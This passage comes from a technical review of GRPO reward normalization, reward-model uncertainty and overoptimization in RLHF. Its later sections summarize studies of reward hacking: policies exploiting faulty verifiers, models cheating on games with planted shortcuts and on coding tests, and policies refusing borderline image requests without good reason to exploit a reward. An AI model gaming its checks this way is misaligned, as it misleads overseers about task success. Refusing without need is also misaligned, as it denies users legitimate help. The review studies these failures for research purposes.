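GRPO and Dr. GRPO both give the most weight to evenly split groups, but the weight falls off more slowly under GRPO. *DisCO* (2025) objects that Dr. GRPO still has a difficulty bias because it weights questions by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. But this weighting follows from maximizing the average success rate, which counts a one-point gain the same on every question. With large groups, GRPO instead maximizes the average of 2·arcsin(√p), a result that Bay and Yearick credit to earlier work. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a one-point gain counts more than twice as much at a success rate of 5% as at 50%.

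They estimated the effect on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with success rates measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With very large groups, problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time receive 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. The effect is smaller with groups of eight, because 44% of them would have all correct or all incorrect answers and produce no update. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

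In the same simulation, which gave each problem its own one-parameter policy, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems to 99%, while Dr. GRPO raised it to 88%. Some of this gap may be due to GRPO learning faster, since its updates are at least twice as large at the same learning rate.

Extra weight on a hard task is desirable when the reward is exact, as on the prime-number question. But a learned reward can have a small spread for other reasons. For example, the responses may be equally good, or the reward model may be unable to distinguish them. GRPO raises the weight in those cases too.

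### How the division enlarges noise

If seven of eight responses receive the same score and the eighth scores slightly higher, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of 2.47 and the others −0.35, no matter how small the difference is. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, uses this case to show how chance can set the direction of a full-size update. It also shows that right-or-wrong rewards are safer. In groups of eight with at least one right and one wrong response, the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.5, while continuous scores put no limit on that factor.

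Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, using a simple model in which each reward is a true value plus noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation scales the total variance to one, regardless of how much of it is noise. The division should therefore help when rewards are reliable and hurt when they are noisy and close together.

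They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 real user prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring eight responses per prompt. They also tried two rewards that multiply quality by a measure of how much a response differs from the others in its group. The table shows win rates judged by GPT-4o, with AlpacaEval figures adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2, with division | AlpacaEval 2, without | Creative writing, with division | Creative writing, without |
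|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% | 53.8% | 65.3% | 71.9% |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 69.7% | 68.8% |

Dropping the division improved five of the six results, and the one decline was well within the margin of error. It also made the answers more varied in all three cases. On competition mathematics, where the reward was 1 or 0 and free of noise, it had little effect.

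*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found a similar null result with a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the standard method. On average, its advantage was smaller than the difference between its two runs. But training lasted only 80 steps, so the methods had little time to diverge.

The contrast between learned and exact rewards fits the noise argument's prediction, but Li and colleagues didn't isolate noise as the cause. Removing the division also changes the average size of the updates and their balance with the KL term. Dividing every group by one batch-wide spread would have kept the average size about the same while still letting pressure differ between prompts.

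Another option is to discard prompts whose rewards have a small spread. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted the training prompts of language-model agents by reward variance. Prompts with almost no variance still produced sizable reward gradients that carried little useful information, while the KL and entropy terms were equally strong on every prompt. Their filter takes prompts in order of decreasing variance until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. If four prompts have variances of 5, 3, 1 and 1 and the share is 80%, it keeps the first two. The filter improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

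But noise in a learned reward adds to the variance, so such a filter could keep the noisiest prompts. Dr. GRPO has the same weakness because it doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 on each of two prompts, and the true rewards have a variance of 1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. Typical advantages are then 1.12 and 0.51, so the second prompt gets almost half as much pressure as the first, although 96% of its reward variance is noise.

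### The case for dividing

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing each prompt's gradient by its reward spread as a way of choosing step sizes. A gradient method can take long steps where the objective is nearly straight but needs short ones where it curves sharply. They prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the curvature of a prompt's success rate near the current policy is at most a constant times the prompt's reward spread. Dividing by the spread therefore gives each prompt a step suited to its curvature.

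The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per question, and prompts whose updates don't interfere. Under these assumptions, GRPO has a better convergence guarantee than undivided updates if the average spread over training stays below 0.4. The largest possible spread is 0.5, and the average was about 0.19 in one of the paper's runs.

In experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, the division raised training accuracy by about 3 points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones after 300 iterations. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mostly solved problems showed no clear difference between dividing by the group's spread, dividing by the batch's spread and not dividing at all.

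A variant called IS-GRPO did best in that last experiment. It samples questions in proportion to their spread, then divides each update by the spread. The two operations cancel on average, so each question's total weight is what it would be without the division. This suggests that well-sized steps can help without giving more total weight to questions with a small spread.

Curvature determines how far the policy can safely move, but not whether the update direction is right. Ge and colleagues analyze only rewards that a program can check, where a small spread in a prompt's rewards means that the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. With a learned reward, a small spread can mean that the update direction is mostly noise.

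Dropping the division also has risks when a team adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) trained small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. Without the division, the share of correctly formatted outputs fell from 76% to zero, and average accuracy fell from 30.2% to 29.3%. Normalizing each reward separately before combining them raised correct formatting to 81% and accuracy to 32.8%. A developer may care about a small difference in reward, so its size alone can't show whether it is noise.

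### Subtracting the estimated noise

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to measure the noise directly. Their method, UARM, trains a reward model to predict quantiles of the rating a response would receive (the values that 10% of ratings fall below, 20% fall below, and so on). Each quantile has its own loss. For the 90th percentile, a prediction that is too low is penalized nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the loss is lowest at the value that 90% of ratings fall below. The predicted median serves as the reward.

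The predicted quantiles may be too close together, so UARM checks them against held-out ratings, a technique called conformal prediction. Suppose the quantiles divide the scale into ten bands that should each contain a tenth of the ratings. For each held-out response, UARM starts with the narrowest band, then tries the narrowest block of two adjacent bands, and so on, until the block contains the actual rating. It then picks the smallest number of bands that is enough for 90% of the responses. If that number is nine, the interval for a new response is its narrowest block of nine bands.

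These intervals cover 90% of ratings on average if new responses resemble the held-out ones. As a policy trains, its responses become less like them, and the ferry notice in Faroese may not have resembled them to begin with. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift could make the intervals less reliable.

UARM turns each interval into a noise variance,

N = (interval width / z)²,

where z is 1.645 for a 90% interval. This makes the noise variance four times too large. A 90% interval for a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the center, so its full width is 3.29 standard deviations. The formula should divide half the width by z.

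The next step subtracts the average noise variance from the variance V of the rewards in the group. The remainder, S, is the estimated signal variance. (If the result is negative, UARM sets S to a tiny positive number.) The advantage of a response with reward r is

A = S/(S + N) · (r − group mean)/√S.

The first factor is the reliability weight from the shrinkage argument, here computed for each response. If all the responses are equally noisy, S + N equals V, and the formula becomes

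A = √(S/V) · (r − group mean)/√V.

The second factor is GRPO's usual advantage. Pan and colleagues write that UARM reduces to standard GRPO in this case, but the factor √(S/V), the ratio of the signal's standard deviation to the total standard deviation, remains and weights the whole prompt. If noise makes up three quarters of the variance, this factor halves every update from that prompt, which is what a team would want on a noisy prompt.

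The error in the noise formula makes this weight much too low. If noise is 20% of the variance, the weight should be 0.89, but UARM would estimate the noise at 80% and use 0.45. Once the true share reaches 25%, the estimated noise accounts for all the variance and the prompt gets almost no update.

The interval describes individual ratings while the reward is their median, a deeper problem that halving the width would not fix. When a toast divides readers, the interval stays wide even if the reward model estimates the median almost exactly. The scores in the group contain none of that variation between raters, so subtracting it removes real differences between responses.

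UARM also keeps the ordinary group mean, which a single bad score can distort. In an example from the paper, a reward model gives 8 to a good, brief tip and 20 to one padded with buzzwords. The group's mean is 9, so GRPO gives the good tip an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. Scores of 5 and 3 for the other two responses would fit these figures. If the padded tip has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, UARM lowers its advantage to +0.39. But the good tip is still below the mean, and its advantage falls to −0.22. Weighting the mean by reliability would lower it to about 6 and make the good tip's advantage positive.

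Pan and colleagues trained no policies, so their experiments don't test any of this. They measured how well reward models predicted ratings on the half of the test responses that each method was most confident about. UARM explained 54% of the variance on HelpSteer, compared with 53% for the best alternative, and also did slightly better on two other datasets. The abstract says that UARM reduces overoptimization, but the limitations section leaves evaluation in policy training largely to future work.

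### Advantages that could change sign

SignCert-PO, the method that *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes, does have results from policy training. It builds on Dr. GRPO and focuses on the sign of the advantage, which decides whether training makes a response more or less likely. The final layer of the reward model computes a score as a weighted sum of the response's features h, plus a constant. An advantage A depends only on how far these features are from the group's average h̄. The smallest change to the final layer's weights that could flip the sign of A therefore has size

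Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of the change it guards against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances 2 and 10 from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1, so the multipliers are 0.9 and 0.5 when ε = 0.05, and 0.6 and −1 when ε = 0.2.

A negative multiplier reverses the update, so the policy moves against the score. SignCert-PO chooses ε so that a fixed share of each batch has negative multipliers. That share was 40% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. Because ε is the same throughout a batch, the method can also reduce or reverse the pressure on a whole prompt, for example when its responses have very different features but nearly equal scores.

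The paper tested it on Reddit summaries and on general instructions from the AlpacaFarm benchmark. The table shows how often the gold reward model scored the policy's response above a human-written reference. To keep the policy near familiar responses, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained.

| Task and policy | Before training | Dr. GRPO | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
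| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 47.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 58.1% | 78.3% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 69.1% | 50.0% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 90.0% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 36.0% | 31.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 48.6% | 43.8% | 50.8% |

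SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, although its lead over AdvPO was small in three of them. The Dr. GRPO and SignCert-PO figures are averages over three seeds, but some figures for the other methods come from a single run. The researchers also used the gold win rate to choose every method's settings, which a team without a gold reward couldn't do.

Early stopping doesn't seem to explain SignCert-PO's gain over Dr. GRPO. On summaries, Dr. GRPO's gold reward rose and then fell, and even its peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final gold reward. The KL penalty still mattered, since both methods collapsed when β was only 0.001. SignCert-PO's advantage was largest when the reward model had little training data and its errors were likely worst.

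The method adds almost no computing time and needs neither an ensemble nor the reward model's training data. But it can only detect advantages that a small change to the reward model would reverse. It will therefore miss a firmly learned preference for long answers, just as an ensemble misses a mistake that its members share.

### The cost of a small reward spread

Reducing the pressure also slows learning, even when the reward is accurate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is now the average reward variance across training prompts. Halving every reward cuts the variance to a quarter and makes this minimum time about 1.6 times as long. Dividing every reward by 10 makes it about 4.6 times as long. A small variance makes the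 gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly, so training can't easily speed up later.

One test of this used a reward model made by compressing the differences between responses' gold rewards without changing their order. This model ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.11. The five ordinary reward models used for comparison ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly and had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with less accurate ones. For roughly the first two epochs, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself.

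Across these reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a simple average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow.

Slower learning isn't always worse, because in longer runs the gold reward leveled off sooner, and sometimes fell, with the less accurate reward models. The more accurate ones also typically needed less divergence to reach a given gold reward. A team might still prefer the faster reward model, especially if a fixed training budget keeps it from training for longer.

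Razin and colleagues ran these experiments with an algorithm that subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the spread. GRPO's division would offset much of the slowdown, since it enlarges small reward differences, real or not. Dropping the division to avoid enlarging noise therefore also slows learning from small differences that are real.

A team can partly avoid this problem by rescaling its weights to average one across each batch. If half the prompts have a weight of 1 and the other half 0.5, dividing by the average of 0.75 gives weights of 1.33 and 0.67. The noisy prompts still get half as much pressure as the others, but the average weight stays at one. The team would need to recompute the weights as the policy changes during training, since Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model can clearly separate one policy's responses but barely separate another's.

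## Whether overoptimization falls on hard and ambiguous prompts

A noisy prompt may get half the optimization pressure of a clean one without the policy's answers to it improving. Three separate claims are easy to confuse: that overoptimization is worse on hard or ambiguous prompts, that uncertainty weighting reduces overoptimization on average, and that the reduction happens on those prompts.

### What each claim needs

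A team can test whether overoptimization is worse on hard and ambiguous prompts without weighting the prompts. Before training, it would sort them by vote agreement, reward-model uncertainty or the policy's success rate. It would then train a policy as usual and compare the proxy and gold rewards in each group as training proceeds. The evidence of overoptimization would be a proxy reward that keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. A low gold reward alone isn't enough, since the policy may be unable to do a hard task.

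An average reduction takes two runs to show, one with weights and one without, plus the shuffled-weights control that the UNM-DPO experiments lacked.

To show where the reduction in overoptimization happens, a study has to report both policies' results separately for each group, because the average can mislead. In the earlier two-prompt calculation, scaling the pressure by reliability raised the average true gain from 0.625 to 0.73. The true gain rose from 1 to 1.37 on the clean prompt but fell from 0.25 to 0.09 on the noisy one. The gap between proxy gain and true gain on the noisy prompt also shrank, from 0.75 to 0.26, so a team could truthfully report less overoptimization there even though the policy's answers were worse than they would have been without the weights.

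### The original curves and the KL penalty

Most later tests copy the design that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them. If d is the square root of the divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward followed

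best-of-N: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d).

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. In best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). Halving b doubles the peak reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. The best-of-N formula was chosen from data with N up to 1,000, and it also predicted results at N = 60,000.

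These labels contained no mistakes or disagreement, so the overoptimization came entirely from what the proxies failed to learn. Overoptimization can therefore occur even when annotators agree.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL coefficient. A KL penalty increased the policy's proxy reward at a given divergence, but not its gold reward. With the penalty, the gold reward leveled off earlier, at a point the unpenalized run also passed through, so the effect resembled early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

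If the same is true of individual prompts, a larger β on the ferry notice could stop the policy near its best translation but couldn't improve that translation. A separate β for each prompt could still raise the average, because prompts may peak at different distances. Suppose a = 1 on two prompts, with b = 0.2 on one and 0.4 on the other. Under the best-of-N formula, stopping both at the best shared distance gives an average gold reward of 0.83, while stopping each at its own peak gives 0.94. If the team swaps the two stopping distances, the average drops to 0.47. The published curves are averages over prompts, so they don't show how much b varies or whether any uncertainty measure predicts it.

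In the experiments, a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The larger policy presumably found more of the prompts easy, so this is a weak hint that overoptimization does not depend much on difficulty.

### Noisy labels across a whole dataset

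Aouad and colleagues also tested their scaling law on noisy labels. Under this law, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The law still explained 95% to 96% of the variation in peak gold reward across dataset sizes, compared with about 99% for clean labels.

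This means only that the curve kept its shape. The noise may still have done harm, since a much lower curve could fit equally well. The label flips were also mild. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label flips 38% of the time when the gold rewards differ by half a point but only 5% of the time when they differ by three, so most errors involve nearly equal responses. Every prompt had the same noise scale, and the results are averages over 128 prompts. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-N and reweighted sampled responses, but trained no policies.

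Their theory supports the earlier point that label noise is a reason to apply less optimization pressure mainly while relevant data is scarce. The upper bound on the gain is the same for noisy and clean labels, and with enough comparisons the achievable gain is nearly the same too.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows the damage more directly. It used 12,600 responses per prompt, generated by a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and trained proxies on labels from a gold reward model. In best-of-N, overoptimization was worse with 25% label noise, and also when the proxy had less training data. With some proxies, the gold reward fell from the start.

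A noisy dataset can therefore make overoptimization worse. But a noisy prompt in a mostly clean dataset may not have the same problem, because the proxy could learn to score it from the other prompts.

*TUR-DPO* (2026), which weights DPO updates by uncertainty, has the same limit. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, its win rate was 62.8% with clean labels, compared with 58.7% for ordinary DPO. After 20% of the labels were flipped at random, the win rates were 55.9% and 47.6%. The lead doubled from about 4 points to 8, which suggests that the weighting protects against wrong labels. But random flips affect easy and hard problems alike, so we can't tell from this test whether the weighting helped most on the hard ones.

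### Hard tasks with imperfect verifiers

A hard task needs no protection from overoptimization if its reward is exact. In practice, the reward often comes from a verifier, a program that compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests, and verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. These errors matter more when the policy is rarely right. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. About 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong if the policy is right 90% of the time, but two thirds are wrong if it is right 1% of the time.

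In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), accepted wrong answers contribute to the update in proportion to their share of all accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) explains that a larger starting share can therefore reinforce itself. In a simulation, correctness improved with training when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start. It rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

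They also trained a small language model to rewrite strings of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that a training record made up of prompts, responses, verifier decisions and the policy itself isn't enough to guarantee that an update will help. The same record can fit two different assumptions about which accepted answers are correct, and an update that helps under one can hurt under the other. The result covers regularization such as a KL penalty, and would also cover a prompt weight computed from the spread of verifier rewards. Such a weight might still help on typical problems, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The theorem also doesn't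 cover a reward model trained on human votes, because the votes add information from outside the record.

Checking some of the accepted answers did work. The correction lowers the probability of answers that an audit found to be wrong. It leaves out the part of that adjustment that would change how fast total acceptance rises, so probability moves from wrong accepted answers to correct ones. Correctness reached 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter were. Like sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, auditing adds information where the reward is wrong instead of only reducing optimization pressure.

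Direct comparisons by difficulty give mixed results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests models on games with planted shortcuts, so that a program can check whether they cheated. Most models cheated more on harder levels. But in a version of Wordle with the solution hidden in a file, cheating fell steadily as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models cheated in all 30 attempts when the file was easy to reach and never when it was harder to reach.

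*Countdown-Code* (2026) found less cheating on LeetCode programming problems than on the easier HumanEval ones, and suggests that harder problems are also harder to cheat on. The two findings are compatible if cheating depends on how hard the shortcut is compared with the honest solution. Only *Countdown-Code* followed models through training. In two models, cheating began as the true reward leveled off, and in two others it began as the true reward dropped. Neither paper tested uncertainty weights.

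Changing the reward on some prompts can change the policy's answers to others, because the same parameters produce all the answers. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared verifier repairs that each removed the same number of errors, and the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. A team can't assume that damping the most error-prone prompts will help in proportion to the number of errors it damps, or that the benefit will appear on those prompts.

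### Ambiguous requests about images

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closest to splitting results by prompt ambiguity. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. In a second condition, they added borderline requests to both the training and test prompts. A much larger model then judged whether each response exploited the reward, for example by refusing without good reason.

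The outcome-only reward in the table depends on just the type of request and whether the model refused. The answer-aware reward also compares the response with a reference answer, and the evidence-aware reward checks for words describing the image.

| Reward | Policy size | Exploiting responses, clean prompts | Exploiting responses, ambiguous prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 2B | 42.6% | 48.1% |
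| Outcome-only | 4B | 33.2% | 39.3% |
| Answer-aware | 2B | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Answer-aware | 4B | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Answer-aware | 8B | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Answer-aware | 32B | 11.9% | 15.8% |
| Evidence-aware | 2B | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Only 182 of the 512 test prompts in the last column were ambiguous, so the rate of reward exploitation on them could be much higher than the average. If the 2B policy in the first row still exploited the reward on 42.6% of the other prompts, its rate on the ambiguous ones would be about 58%. But the policy was also trained on a different mix, so that assumption may be wrong. The 5.5-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the consistent direction across rows is more convincing than the difference in any single row.

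This result follows partly from the design of the outcome-only reward, which gave 2.0 for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it. With β = 1, a policy that initially refused half the time would refuse 82% of the time at the optimum. Dividing the reward by 4 would lower that to 59%, still above the initial 50%. When a reward favors the wrong response, lower pressure reduces the shift toward that response but doesn't reverse it.

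Changing the reward had a much larger effect. The answer-aware reward, which scored answering ambiguous requests above refusing them, cut the 2B policy's rate by about 17 points both with and without ambiguous prompts. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reward's design caused the problem, not the difficulty of the data. But the gap between the two conditions persisted under the answer-aware reward, so the incentive to refuse doesn't explain all of it.

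GRPO's division by the reward spread enlarges tiny reward errors, but it also limits huge ones. A separate stress test gave a reward of 5 for one exact refusal phrase and at most 1 for anything else, with −1 as the base score. GRPO policies exploited this in 48% to 53% of responses. Policies trained with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide, did so in 67% to 68%. If one response in eight contains the phrase and the rest score −1, that response's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. However, GRPO was the slowest to reach a high reward, so some of its apparent resistance may be due to slower learning.

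### What the weighting studies measured

The table lists the main methods that have come up so far and what their developers tested.

| Method | Uncertainty signal | Where it acts | Policy trained? | Gold reward tracked? | Split by prompt type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization | Annotators' votes | Weight on each pair | Yes | No, benchmark scores | Benchmark averages |
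| UNM-DPO | Learned scale for each prompt | DPO loss | Yes | No, final win rate | No |
| TUR-DPO | Estimated uncertainty of each pair | DPO loss | Yes | No, final win rate | No |
| Anchored Gaussian reward model | Predicted standard deviation | Choice among sampled responses | Yes, on mean rewards | Yes | No |
| UP-RLHF | Spread of an ensemble | Reward for each response | Yes | Yes | No |
| RAPO | Variance among reward heads | Reward for each response | Yes | Yes | No |
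| SignCert-PO | How easily an advantage changes sign | Advantage of each response | Yes | Yes | No |
| UARM | Width of a prediction interval | Advantage of each response | No | No | No |

The results are averages over mixed prompts: 500 in the PPO runs of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, 800 in the main comparison by Khorasani and colleagues, and 128 for RAPO. These averages can support the claim that weighting helps overall, but they don't separate out hard and ambiguous prompts. Even the overall claim is untested for the interval-based method of Pan and colleagues, because no policy has yet been trained with it.

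Huang and colleagues, whose method uses votes most directly, leave out tie votes when they measure consensus. If three annotators call a pair a tie and a fourth prefers the first response, the one remaining vote counts as full consensus, so the pair would seem to get full weight. *SP^2DPO* (2026), another variant of DPO, offers optional damping where annotations are unstable but doesn't evaluate it exhaustively.

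Splitting the results takes more test prompts than most studies use. If Khorasani and colleagues divided their 800 prompts evenly into two groups, the difference between the groups' win rates would have a 95% margin of about 7 percentage points. If only 5% of the prompts were contested, as the votes in HelpSteer3 suggest, the margin would be about 16 points, which is larger than almost any plausible effect.

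If a team sorts prompts using the same ensemble that sets their weights, prompts whose answers the ensemble confidently overrates will end up in the "certain" group, where nobody expects a problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* argues that filtering by disagreement needs either an outside measure of error or a model of how disagreement relates to the errors evaluators share.

### Gold rewards on contested prompts

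A gold reward model gives each response one score, which works for the ferry notice because competent Faroese speakers would largely agree about the translation. People may disagree about the wedding toast, and one score can't represent their different opinions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models as compressing many human values into a single number. A gold reward model has more parameters, but it does the same.

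In the earlier pair of toasts, readers split evenly between 4 and 0 on the teasing one and all rate the plain one 1.5. A policy that initially writes each kind half the time gets an average rating of 1.75. If training makes it write the teasing kind every time, the average rises to 2, but the share of zero ratings doubles from 25% to 50%. This change would count as an improvement under a gold reward model that predicts average ratings, and as overoptimization under one trained on people who dislike teasing. Adding random noise to either model's labels wouldn't help, because the noise would scatter the labels around that model's scores without representing the other readers.

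The image study has this problem on the prompts that matter most here. Yao and colleagues say the risk of its borderline requests is unclear even to human annotators. But the reference responses always answered these requests and added a short safety note, and the judge was instructed to count a refusal as exploiting the reward if it was unnecessary and the reference gave a normal answer. Someone who would have refused the request might call that refusal correct. The higher rates in the ambiguous condition therefore mix exploitation with disagreement about when to refuse, which the judge's instructions had already settled.

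Having several human annotators judge each comparison could show whether a weighted policy's answers please more people or please the same majority more, and whether fewer people strongly object. Ni and colleagues note that evaluations typically measure only whether a model predicts the majority label, which would discard this information. The annotators who judge the policies should be different from those whose votes sorted the prompts, because a small panel often mistakes a contested prompt for an uncontested one.

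Five annotators comparing a weighted and an unweighted policy on 400 contested and 400 uncontested prompts would make 4,000 judgments, about a tenth of the number in the MultiPref dataset.
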